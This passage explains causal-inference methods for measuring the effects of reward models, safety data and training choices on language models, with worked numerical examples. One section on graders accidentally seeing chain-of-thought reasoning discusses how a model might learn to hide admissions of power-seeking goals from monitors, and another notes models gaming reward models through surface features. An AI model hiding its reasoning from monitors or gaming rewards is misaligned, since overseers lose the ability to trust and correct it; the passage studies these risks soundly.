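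Reward models built from language models have a more direct link to pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever". The Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement, while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then both models still differed from a third, Qwen. If a company builds its reward model and its assistant from the same base, pretraining affects both the supposed instrument and the outcome.

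Exclusion is plausible for the text itself if the company uses the reward model only during training. It fails if the company also uses the reward model to choose among finished answers before users see them. It also fails when the reward model measures the outcome, as it does for the figures 0.083 and 0.049 above, because the measured toxicity then depends directly on the choice of reward model. Measuring toxicity with the held-out classifiers avoids this second problem.

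The best evidence in defence of Xia and colleagues is that they used off-the-shelf reward models, none of which came from the language model under training, and that the improvement carried over to classifiers trained on other datasets. This is hard to explain if the model had merely learned the quirks of one classifier. They also say that they "slightly generalize" the use of an instrument and that their reward models may not meet its requirements perfectly. On this reading, the instrument is an analogy that suggested a useful weighting rule. The evidence supports the rule but does not establish independence, since classifiers trained on similar labelled text can share the same mistakes.

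The graph also shows little need for an instrument, because both of the confounding paths that Xia and colleagues identify run through the prompt, and comparing two models on the same prompt blocks them. The remaining association between confidence and insults is stored in the model's weights and is part of their effect on the output. It is a bias in the everyday sense of an undesirable tendency, not confounding, which is an error in estimating an effect.

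Earlier work on reinforcement learning from past records used the term "instrument" more conventionally. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines an instrument as an outside influence on the decision-maker's actions that affects rewards only through those actions. The reward is part of the outcome.

### Randomly assigned response templates

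A different proposal tries to separate the quality of an answer from its appearance. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the observation that reward models favour surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. A model can then raise its score by changing how its answers look. Fokoué proposes assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content, and using the template as an instrument. The paper contains no experiment with templates. It draws the problem as

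response → surface features → estimated preference ← unobserved preferences → true preference

The instrument is the template, the treatment is the response (or its quality), and the outcome is the true preference. The estimate is the covariance between template and preference divided by the covariance between template and response. With two templates and a numerical treatment, this is the Wald ratio.

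The graph needs at least one more arrow, from the response to the true preference, because without it no response could be better than another. It also has no confounder of the response and the true preference. Surface features mediate part of the response's effect on the score, and an instrument does not by itself remove a mediated effect.

A graph closer to the stated aim would have a writer's skill affecting both the quality of an answer and its format, and both of those affecting the rating:

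skill → quality → rating

skill → format → rating

template → format

Skill is now a confounder, because skilled writers may also produce tidier answers. Random assignment makes the template independent of skill, but the template may fail the relevance condition. If it constrains only format, as Fokoué intends, it does not change quality, so the first stage is zero and the ratio is undefined.

A template could change quality as well, for instance by making the writer address every part of a question. Relevance would then hold, but exclusion would fail, because the template would also affect ratings through appearance, as Fokoué's own premise implies. Suppose that one point of quality is worth one point of rating. A template with headings raises quality by 0.2 points and adds another 0.5 points to the rating by making the answer look organized. Ratings rise by 0.7 points, so the estimated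 effect of quality is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, when the true effect is 1. Fokoué avoids this in theory by using the true preference, which format does not affect, as the outcome. But nobody observes that preference directly, and format distorts the ratings that stand in for it.

The design could work if raters never saw the template. An editor could put every answer into the same plain format before anyone rated it, so that the template affected ratings only through content. Headings and bullet points are easy to remove, though length and a confident tone are not. Randomizing templates would also be a good way to measure the effect of format itself. A developer could estimate how many rating points a bulleted list adds and subtract them before training.

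### Subtracting the effect of a known confounder

Loghmani takes the subtraction approach in a method called DeconfoundLM. It assumes that an observed outcome, such as the click rate of a headline, is a sum:

outcome = effect of the text and other features + effect of known confounders + noise

The researcher names the confounders, estimates their effect on the outcome, subtracts it, and trains a reward model on what is left. Reinforcement learning then uses that reward model as usual. Loghmani's example is a site that rents out holiday homes. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because they are cheap. If the site subtracts the effect of price, a model trained on the corrected figures is rewarded less for advertising a luxury property as affordable.

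The researcher uses the instrument to estimate the effect of the confounder, which in the holiday example is price. A simple regression of bookings on price would be misleading if cheap listings also had better titles. In this step, price is therefore the treatment, bookings are the outcome and title quality is the confounder. The researcher needs an instrument for price, such as fuel costs in the case of airline tickets.

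Loghmani tested the method in a simulation built on real sports headlines, with a model of 360 million parameters. Each headline received an invented performance score:

performance = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

Sentiment, or how positive the headline is, stands for quality. Popularity depends on whether the headline names a team from the West Coast (1 point), the centre of the country (2) or the East Coast (3). In the "orthogonal" scenario, popularity has nothing else in it except noise. In the "entangled" scenario, Loghmani also subtracts 10.5 times the sentiment from popularity, to imitate sad events that draw a large audience. Substituting this into the equation gives

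performance = −0.05 × sentiment + 0.1 × region points + noise

Positive headlines now perform slightly worse than negative ones, although the quality term has not changed. Loghmani trained reward models on different versions of the score and measured the average sentiment of 3,000 headlines that the final models wrote.

| Training signal | Sentiment, orthogonal | Sentiment, entangled |
|---|---|---|
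| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Observed performance | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Performance, with popularity given in the text | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Performance, with popularity added in the last layer | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |

DeconfoundLM beat the best baseline by 0.020 in the orthogonal scenario, which is well within the error from five training runs, and by 0.329 in the entangled scenario. The later workshop abstract of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports a score more than 16% higher than those of other methods under entangled confounding. Those methods included ODIN, which assumes that the true reward does not depend on the confounder.

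Loghmani does not name the instrument used in the simulation, but the team's region is the obvious candidate. The graph would be

region → popularity → performance

sentiment → popularity, and sentiment → performance

Relevance holds because region is part of the formula for popularity, and exclusion holds because region appears nowhere else in the formula for performance. Independence is a little less certain, even in a simulation, because the headlines are real and a region whose teams were losing might have gloomier ones. On a real news site, exclusion would need an argument too, since a team's region also affects when its games end and therefore when stories about them appear.

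The large margin should be interpreted with care. A reward model given both the text and popularity could in principle have found the right answer, because the simulation computes performance as the sum of a text effect and a popularity effect. The baselines failed to separate the two after one pass over 10,000 headlines. DeconfoundLM had an easier task because popularity had already been removed, and it assumes the same additive formula that the simulation used.

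The entangled scenario also has two interpretations with the same equations, and subtracting the effect of popularity is right under only one of them. If a sad event causes both the gloomy headline and the large audience, popularity is a confounder and its effect should be removed. If the gloomy headline itself attracts the audience, popularity is part of the headline's effect, and a publisher who cared about clicks would be right to train on the raw score. Loghmani acknowledges a similar uncertainty about the Upworthy records, where monthly changes in clicks might come partly from changes in the editorial staff, and uses a simulation for that reason.

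For safety data, the method's larger limitation is that it assumes, as backdoor adjustment does, that the remaining error averages zero given everything the researcher has recorded. An engineer's unrecorded hunch would violate that assumption.

### Using a small randomized dataset

Lin and colleagues, who later wrote the paper on omitted variables discussed above, do without an instrument. Many datasets come from crowdsourcing platforms that assign texts to readers at random, and Lin and colleagues treat these as experiments. Their method, causal preference optimization, estimates how well readers would respond to a new model by reweighting the ratings:

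estimated response = average of rating × (probability that the new model writes the text / probability of the text in the experiment)

Suppose the experiment showed each of two texts to half of the readers, and the average ratings were 60 and 40. If a model would write the first text 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, their weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 56, which is the average rating readers would give the model's texts. Training adjusts the model to raise this number. The experiment must include every text the model might write, which is only approximately possible for real language.

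Such weights can make the estimate very noisy, so a second version adds a model that predicts ratings and can learn from a much larger set of confounded data. The method then corrects the model's errors by adding the weighted average difference between actual and predicted ratings in the randomized data. Lin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities in the experiment or the predictions are correct. The probabilities are known in a true experiment, but they found that estimating them with a fine-tuned language model worked better in practice, so the guarantee applies less exactly to their results.

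Lin and colleagues tested the method on short texts arguing that the United States should support the protesters in Hong Kong. To simulate severe confounding, they reversed the sign of every rating used to train the prediction model. A method that relied on predictions alone got significantly worse, while the version that also used randomized ratings improved somewhat, which they leave unexplained. GPT-4 judged which texts were more persuasive, and it agreed with people about as weakly as they agreed with one another (0.22 and 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reversing every rating is an unusual form of confounding, because it damages the data uniformly instead of depending on who read what.

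Compared with DeconfoundLM, this approach needs no list of confounders and no argument for exclusion. It does need an experiment, though a fairly small one may be enough. Randomly assigning texts to readers prevents readers from choosing what they rate, but it does not separate the features of a text from one another. If good answers in the dataset are also long, a model can still learn to write long answers. For the Hong Kong texts, the researchers also randomized the content. For each text they drew two or three of seven themes, such as bravery or mistreatment, and then drew a passage on each theme from a pool of about 20. This puts into practice an idea similar to Fokoué's templates. Because the random draw directly determines the feature of interest, researchers can compare ratings without dividing by a first stage.

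### Cleaning the signal and measuring the training

Improving the reward signal changes what a model is trained to do, but it does not measure how much the training changed the model. In Loghmani's simulation, the average sentiment of headlines rose from 0.476 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.850 with DeconfoundLM. Loghmani measured this effect by comparing versions of one small model trained in different ways, and used the instrument only to estimate how popularity affects clicks.

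The two problems also differ in their unit of analysis, which is a rated text for a confounded reward signal (a company may have millions of these) and a training run for the effect of safety training. If the company in the invented example corrected every label in its safety set, the set might work better, but the engineers would still use it more often on risky base models, so the original confounding would remain.

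*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) comes closer to measurement. It estimates how well each of several language models would perform, using records in which the choice of model for each task was confounded. Its unbiased baseline uses only data from an experiment that picked among the models with equal probability. The treatment is a finished model, so the estimates reflect much more than safety training.

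A valid design could use reward models if a random draw between them came before training. For each run, a company might randomly draw one of two reward models, one trained with safety ratings and one without, and let engineers overrule the draw when they had reason to. The draw would be the instrument, and the reward model actually used would be the treatment. The instrument would be independent because the draw was random, even if the reward models were biased. Exclusion and the number of runs would matter as they did for the scheduling flag.

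## Using cutoffs and training order as natural experiments

An instrument that varies between training runs requires many runs, which few developers have. But a single run contains a very large number of training examples, and a mechanical rule often determines which examples the model is trained on and when. Economists exploit such rules with regression discontinuity, which compares units just on either side of a cutoff, and difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Two studies have applied these designs to language models, though neither concerns safety. They don't need an instrument in the strict sense, because the rule fully determines the treatment in both.

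### A cutoff in the vocabulary

A program called a tokeniser splits text into pieces called subwords before a language model reads it. The tokeniser's vocabulary is the fixed list of subwords it may use. If "hello" is on the list, the model receives it as one piece; otherwise, it may receive "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much having "hello" in the vocabulary changes the probability that a trained model gives to those characters.

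A comparison of strings inside and outside the vocabulary would be confounded, because the vocabulary favours frequent strings. Comparing subwords near the vocabulary's cutoff avoids this problem. Byte-pair encoding, a common algorithm for building the vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly adds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the text. This ranks the subwords, and the developer stops at a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. The subwords ranked 31,999 and 32,001 are about equally common, but only the first is included.

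For each subword, let Y₁ be the log-probability of its characters, averaged over the contexts where they appear, if the subword is in the vocabulary. Let Y₀ be the same quantity if it is not. The estimand (the quantity the study aims to measure) is

ψ = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) among subwords ranked at the cutoff

Each subword shows only one of the two values. The design therefore rests on a continuity assumption, that the averages of Y₁ and Y₀ both change smoothly with rank around the cutoff. Any sudden jump there must then come from inclusion. Lesci and colleagues took a window of 5,000 subwords around the cutoff and fitted

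Y = α + β × rank/1000 + ψ × W + error

where W is 1 for subwords in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The β term absorbs the gradual change with rank and ψ is the jump. Estimates were unstable with windows smaller than 500 subwords and settled down with at least 1,000 on each side.

Developers rarely publish which subwords would have come next after the cutoff, so the researchers could not use released models. They built a tokeniser with 320,000 subwords, cut it down to about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000, and trained their own Llama-style models with 57 million to 850 million parameters. In the smallest model, which was the default, strings inside the cutoff had a log-probability of −7.72 and strings outside it −10.60. Being inside the cutoff therefore raised a string's log-probability by 2.88 nats (units of the natural logarithm), making it roughly 17 times as probable. The effect was about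 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7, in the largest model, and it was also weaker with the smallest vocabulary. It fell sharply at the start of training and then grew slowly. The growth is odd because the researchers prove that a perfect model would show no effect.

The estimate describes one trained model. Training many models with different tokenisers would instead give the average effect for a family of models, but would require far more computation. Using one model requires assuming that including one subword does not affect the outcome for another. That assumption fails when one subword is part of a longer one, as "he" is part of "hello". The researchers knew to expect the problem in these cases, so they could limit it by dropping the shorter subword.

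### Training order and memorisation

An earlier study used the order of training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, defined memorisation as the effect of training on a passage upon the model's ability to predict that same passage. For passages that the model trained on at step g, the estimand at a later checkpoint c is

τ(g, c) = average of (Y at c after training on the passage at g − Y at c without ever training on it)

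Here Y is the log-likelihood of the passage, a measure of how well the model predicts it. The second term is a counterfactual, and the difference-in-differences estimator fills it in with passages held out of training:

estimate = (change in Y for trained passages from just before g to c) − (change in Y for held-out passages over the same period)

Suppose the average log-likelihood rises from −5,000 to −4,900 nats for a batch and from −5,050 to −4,970 for the held-out passages. The estimate is 100 − 80 = 20 nats. The rise of 80 is what the model learned about text in general, and the remaining 20 is specific to the passages it trained on.

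This calculation requires parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's score would have changed by the same amount, on average, as the score of the held-out passages. It also requires that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. The two groups may start at different levels, which helps when a developer has removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. In pretraining, random shuffling makes parallel trends easy to believe.

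Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia, a suite of eight public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 saved checkpoints. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model retained nothing measurable. The immediate effect of training on a passage rose and fell with the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights. By the end of the first pass through the data, models had forgotten many passages and remembered the most recent ones best. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model. The researchers suggest that developers who must train on text the model should not memorise could put it early in training.

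The parallel-trends assumption is less likely to hold for safety data. If a developer adds conversations because the model has just failed on them, some of those failures will have happened by chance, and the model would do better on a second attempt even without training. The estimator would count that improvement as an effect of the safety data.

### A classifier cutoff for safety data

Developers often have what they need for a similar study of safety data. Suppose a classifier gives every conversation in a large pool a harm score from 0 to 1, and the pipeline puts those scoring at least 0.7 into the safety set, each paired with a refusal. Staff sometimes override the cutoff by adding conversations that scored too low or removing some that scored high enough. After training, the developer sends the model the opening request of every conversation in the pool, whether or not it entered the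 set, and records which ones the model refuses.

A naive comparison would greatly exaggerate the effect. The model might refuse 90% of requests from the set and 15% of the others, mostly because the first group is more harmful. At the cutoff the groups are alike. Say that inclusion jumps there from 10% to 80% and refusal from 55% to 62%. Because staff overrides make the rule imperfect, this is a "fuzzy" discontinuity, and crossing the cutoff is an instrument for inclusion. Its effect is the Wald ratio of the two jumps:

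(62 − 55) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 7/0.7 = 10 points

At the cutoff, 70% of conversations are compliers, meaning they enter the set only if their score reaches 0.7. Inclusion raises the refusal rate by 10 points among these conversations. The 7 points measure the effect of the classifier's rule when staff are free to overrule it. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025) compares this to the effect of assigning patients to a drug in a trial, whether or not they take it.

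*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) gives the general argument for using an algorithm's recommendation as an instrument. The algorithm uses only inputs that the analyst can also see, so once the analyst holds those inputs fixed, nothing hidden can influence the recommendation, even if a person makes the final decision. Holding them fixed is essential. In the paper's study of American relief funding for hospitals during the Covid pandemic, an analysis that used eligibility as an instrument without this adjustment suggested that each extra million dollars let a hospital take 3.25 more Covid patients. With the adjustment, the estimates were zero or negative.

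Their method also covers rules with several inputs, such as separate scores for violence, self-harm and fraud. For each conversation, the analyst draws many random points close to its scores and calculates the proportion that the rule would select. If the proportion is zero or one, the conversation is far from any boundary and the analyst drops it. The analyst then compares the remaining conversations while controlling for this proportion.

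### Checking the conditions

The cutoff meets the relevance condition because, according to the records, inclusion jumps by 70 points there. Precision is less of a problem than it was with training runs because there are so many conversations. If 1,000 conversations on each side were close enough to the cutoff to compare directly, the estimate of 10 points would have a standard error of about 3 points. As in the citation study, that precision applies only to the model tested.

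Independence here means that conversations just above and just below 0.7 would have had similar refusal rates if none of them had entered the set. It fails if someone can control the score precisely. A contractor whose pay depends on accepted conversations might reword each one until it reached 0.7, and the conversations just above the line would then be the work of the more persistent contractors. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) recommends several checks that carry over directly:

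- Count the conversations on each side. A pile just above 0.7 suggests manipulation.
- Look for jumps in anything fixed before safety training, such as length, language or topic. The best candidate is the refusal rate of the checkpoint from just before safety training, which should pass smoothly through 0.7.
- Repeat the analysis at false cutoffs, such as 0.6 and 0.8, where inclusion does not jump.
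- Vary the width of the window.

In the guide's example of US Senate elections, a narrow Democratic win raises the party's later vote share by about 10 points, while the estimates at two false cutoffs are 2.3 and −0.3 points.

Exclusion is the condition most likely to fail, because developers who have a harm score tend to use it more than once. They might also use the 0.7 cutoff to remove conversations from the general chat data, where the model would otherwise have learned from helpful answers to them. If that removal alone raised refusal by 2 points, only 5 of the 7 points would come from the safety set, and the true effect would be 5/0.7, or about 7 points rather than 10. A filter in the finished product could be worse, because if it blocks every request scoring 0.7 or more, refusals will jump at the cutoff even if training had no effect. Developers can avoid this by testing the model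 with the filter off, but they cannot undo other uses of the cutoff during training.

Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023), in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, describe the same difficulty in a study of 11,306 HIV patients in South Africa. Patients became eligible for immediate treatment if their count of a type of immune cell was below 350, and the outcome was whether they stayed in care. A low count might also lead a doctor to order more tests, which could bring patients back for reasons other than the treatment. They point out that exclusion would be more plausible for an outcome like HIV symptoms, which only the treatment is likely to change. To check exclusion for the safety set, an engineer would have to search the code for every step that reads the score.

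The no-defiers condition depends on how staff override the classifier. Suppose a reviewer adds borderline conversations that the classifier missed, but deletes borderline ones that it selected, to keep only clear cases in the set. A conversation that this reviewer would add at a score of 0.69 and delete at 0.71 is a defier. Logs of who overrode which decisions, and why, would help researchers check whether this happens.

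### What one model's examples have in common

Even if every condition above holds, the estimate of 10 points may be a poor measure of how well the safety training works. Developers train on a request for a bomb recipe so that the model will refuse similar requests, including those in conversations that never entered the set. When this works, training on one example changes behaviour on the rest, which is called spillover, and comparing examples within one model subtracts any effect they share.

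Assume for simplicity that including a conversation in the safety set always adds 10 percentage points to its refusal rate, on top of the effect that the set as a whole has on all borderline requests. The three cases below would then produce identical data at the cutoff.

| | No spillover | Spillover raises refusal | Spillover lowers refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate with no safety set | 54% | 30% | 70% |
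| Shared effect of the set | 0 | +24 | −16 |
| Extra effect of a conversation's own inclusion | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Refusal just below the cutoff (10% included) | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Refusal just above the cutoff (80% included) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Effect of the whole set on a conversation in it | +10 | +34 | −6 |

The discontinuity gives an estimate of 10 points in every case. In the middle case, the set's true effect is more than three times that. In the last case, the set makes the model refuse borderline requests less often, perhaps because staff also added many examples of helpful answers to sensitive but harmless questions.

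Auerbach, Cai and Rafi (2024), in *Regression Discontinuity Design with Spillovers*, show when this cancellation occurs. In their model, each unit affects others whose scores lie within a certain distance of its own. If that distance is much larger than the analyst's window, units on both sides of the cutoff have almost the same neighbours, so the spillovers cancel and the design estimates only the direct effect of changing one unit's treatment alone. If the distance is much smaller than the window, most units above the cutoff have only treated neighbours and most units below it have only untreated ones, so the design estimates the total effect of treating every unit. At intermediate distances, the design estimates a mixture that has no clear interpretation and can be close to zero even when both effects are large.

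Safety training that generalises resembles the case of long distances, because training a model to refuse in some conversations can change its behaviour in conversations at every score. A little of the effect could also spread over short distances, between near-copies of a conversation that have almost the same score. The comparison is loose, because two conversations that both score 0.7 may have nothing else in common, and a model presumably generalises by content rather than by harm score.

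The shared effect can also have the opposite sign in practice. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in Malawi that offered some students about $10 if they scored in the top 15% on an examination. Near the cutoff, winning the money seemed to improve the next year's test scores. But the offer lowered scores by more than twice as much, possibly because the target discouraged students, and the programme's overall effect was negative. Discouragement is a different mechanism from generalisation, since a conversation has no incentives, but the analyst has the same problem because everyone near the cutoff faced the same rule. Imai and colleagues could estimate the rule's effect only because the experiment had also randomly assigned students to a group without it, and even then they needed an assumption akin to rank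 invariance. For a safety set, the counterpart of that group is another training run.

Cutoffs can also help estimate some of the spillover between training examples. *Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference* (Dal Torrione, Arduini and Forastiere, 2024) shows that the ordinary design still identifies an average direct effect when units influence one another, and that a second analysis can use the neighbours' scores to estimate the indirect effect. The paper applies this approach to a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school, counting children of the same sex, grade and village as neighbours. A developer could similarly find the most similar conversations in the pool for each request, then compare requests whose neighbours scored just above 0.7 with requests whose neighbours scored just below. This would show whether training the model to refuse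 a request also changes how it responds to close variants. It would miss any effect that reaches all requests equally, and the analyst has to decide correctly in advance which conversations can affect which.

Difference-in-differences also removes the shared effect. If refusals rise from 30% to 64% on conversations in the safety set and from 30% to 54% on similar held-out ones, the estimate is again 10 points. In studies of memorisation, researchers subtract general learning on purpose, but for safety training the 24 points removed are most of the benefit. The records still contain the 24-point rise on held-out conversations, and it measures the shared effect for that model if the developer trained only on safety data between the two checkpoints. If the developer also trained on other data in that period, the rise has the same problem as the comparison of base and post-trained models.

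### Questions about single examples

A within-model comparison is the right tool for measuring how training on an example changes the model's response to that example. It can help show whether a model has learned a general lesson or only particular requests. A model that refuses its training requests far more often than equally harmful ones just below the cutoff has generalised poorly, and a high test score could hide this. If a safety test reuses conversations from the safety set, the discontinuity estimates how much the reuse inflates the score on borderline items, which here is 10 points.

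The estimate is also useful to a developer who wants the model to refuse one more borderline request and is considering adding that conversation to a set of many thousands. The addition barely changes the set as a whole, so the developer needs the direct effect. If the developer assumes that the shared effect is not negative, 10 points is a lower bound on the whole set's effect on compliers at the cutoff. The last column of the table shows how much depends on that assumption.

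Within-model comparisons work best for narrow, separate changes. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and ran ten experiments in a single training run, altering 1.8% of the training data in total. One experiment taught the model facts about invented entities, and another added answers to benchmark questions to the training text. Questions repeated 4 times inflated the benchmark score by about one percentage point, and questions repeated 144 times inflated it by 19. The researchers also devised a test for interactions between the experiments, which trains an existing checkpoint further on the altered data, and found the interactions negligible. Facts about an invented entity are unlikely to change a model's answers about other things, but training a model to refuse harmful requests is meant to change its other answers, so a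 safety dataset that passed this independence test would not have had its main intended effect.

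## Training accidents that changed what was rewarded

To measure an effect that all of a model's outputs share, researchers need training runs that differ for a reason unrelated to how the models behave, because comparing examples within one model cannot reveal it. Developers sometimes create such a difference by mistake. Nobody introduces a software error in response to a model's failures, so an error that changes the reward is an appealing candidate for an instrument. The companies that disclosed the errors below did not analyse them this way.

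### OpenAI's exposed reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well they can tell from it what the model does. If the reward depends on the content of the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of informative reasoning.

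In May 2026 OpenAI reported that graders in some of its reinforcement learning runs had accidentally seen the models' reasoning. These graders are language models that score transcripts, and the scores feed into the reward. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). The AI safety group Redwood Research assessed the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

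OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability. Showing graders the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' results on a set of monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that Instant's monitorability score was unaffected.

The rerun is the best of this evidence because it compares whole training runs, so it would detect an effect on all of the model's reasoning. But a pair of runs does not show how much the score varies by chance. GPT-5.4 Thinking has only a before-and-after comparison, which also includes the effects of everything else the model learned in those stages.

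### How much the graders' scores changed

In the terms of the method, the accident is the instrument, the pressure that the reward puts on the reasoning is the treatment, and monitorability is the outcome. The Wald ratio would be

change in monitorability due to the accident / change in pressure due to the accident.

An instrumental variables estimate divides by the first stage, which here is the effect of seeing the reasoning on graders' scores. OpenAI's measurements cannot distinguish that effect from zero. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood Research thinks two such graders might plausibly disagree on 3% of trajectories. If so, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores.

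That would be a tiny effect per trajectory, but the training run was very large. Redwood Research guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the model received altered rewards on

10 trillion × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

This could be more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly such training damages monitorability has used. The argument assumes that the effects of weak pressure add up proportionally, so that a very slight influence on many trajectories has as much effect as a strong influence on a few. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against this but says that the companies' own teams probably know much more.

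Redwood Research also describes a case that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the score only in those. That is 1.5 in 100,000 of all trajectories (the review gives 1.5 in 10,000, an arithmetic error). Over a long training run, the model might stop mentioning such goals while its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

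OpenAI had partly anticipated the objection with experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model, but the pressure did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but rare admissions might change at a different speed. It estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident suppressed such admissions, and says OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

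A developer could measure this first stage much more precisely by grading stored trajectories again, with and without the reasoning. Several thousand would be enough to tell 4% disagreement from 3% if the developer averaged over many wordings of the prompt. Redwood Research asks for a similar figure, the average difference between the two kinds of score divided by the standard deviation of the reward. A grader that reacted only to rare admissions would barely change even that average, so the developer would need to examine the trajectories containing admissions separately. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. This framework might eventually provide a standard unit for the treatment.

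### What a weak instrument does to an estimate

The scheduling flag from the invented example shows why a small first stage is a problem even when the instrument meets every other condition. With 1,000 runs, the flag raised use of the safety set by 35 percentage points, and the estimated effect was −11.4 points. If the flag raised use by only 5 points, with the same mix of risky and calm bases among the compliers, flagged runs would have harm rates 0.57 points lower on average, and −0.57/0.05 is still −11.4.

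In any one sample, however, the first stage has a standard error of about 3 points. If the numerator were exactly right, the estimate would be −28.6 if the first stage came out at 2 points instead of 5, and −7.1 if it came out at 8. In about one sample in twenty, the measured first stage would be negative, as if the flag discouraged use of the safety set. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, explains that the estimate behaves like one normally distributed quantity divided by another. Extreme estimates are therefore common when the denominator is often close to zero.

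A weak instrument also pulls the estimate towards the naive one. If the flag had no effect at all, flagged and unflagged runs would still differ slightly, by chance, in how many used the safety set, and those differences would come entirely from the engineers' choices. Dividing the difference in harm by the difference in training would therefore repeat the naive comparison with much more noise. The naive estimate in that case is −1.4 points, and the ratios would centre on it, but half of them would be more than 24 points away from it.

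Researchers often judge an instrument's strength by the first-stage F-statistic. With one instrument, this is the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, squared. A common rule requires F to exceed 10. Londschien traces the rule to Staiger and Stock. They showed that with one instrument and an expected F of at least 10, the bias is at most a tenth of the naive estimate's bias, and a nominal 95% interval contains the truth at least 85% of the time.

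Keane and Neal (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, argue for a higher standard of instrument strength. They show that when F is between 10 and 20, the naive estimate has a high probability of being closer to the truth than the instrumental estimate. The original flag has an F of 140 with 1,000 runs but only 14 with 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, the instrumental estimate would usually be closer to the truth here, because the engineers' choices hide most of the effect in the naive estimate. With milder confounding it might not be, and an analyst rarely knows how bad the confounding is.

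### Intervals that remain valid

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It treats the ratio as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the denominator may be close to zero. According to Londschien, such intervals are too narrow with weak instruments and miss the true value too often. Keane and Neal add that the standard error tends to be too small in samples where the estimate falls near the naive one, so the most confounded results can look the most precise.

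The problem may be less serious when there is only one instrument, as with a single accident. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) shows that the usual standard error then grows as the first stage weakens, so the confidence interval stays reliable unless the confounding is extraordinarily strong. The paper measures confounding by the correlation between the unexplained parts of treatment and outcome, which is only about 0.4 in the invented example.

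The Anderson–Rubin method avoids the problem by never dividing by the first stage. The analyst picks a candidate effect b and subtracts it from the outcome of every trained run, which gives

Y − b × D.

If b is the true effect among compliers, this adjusted outcome has the same average in flagged and unflagged runs. For every possible b, the analyst tests whether the two averages differ, and keeps the values that the test does not reject. The set of kept values contains the true effect 95% of the time in large samples, however weak the instrument. The table shows the results of both methods on samples of 1,000 runs that match the expected figures exactly.

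| | Flag moves 35% of runs | Flag moves 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage F | 140 | 2.7 |
| Estimated effect | −11.4 | −11.4 |
| Usual 95% interval | −15.4 to −7.4 | −42 to +19 |
| Anderson–Rubin 95% set | −15.8 to −7.6 | every value |

The last entry is correct. If the first stage might be zero, the data can't put an upper limit on the effect, because an enormous effect on almost no runs would look the same as no effect. Getting F back to 140 with the weaker flag would take about 52,000 runs. The method has little disadvantage when the instrument is strong, and *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) notes that with a single instrument it misses the fewest effects among several classes of test. Keane and Neal recommend it even for strong instruments. When they applied it to papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2011 and 2023, it often reversed the conclusions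 of the usual test.

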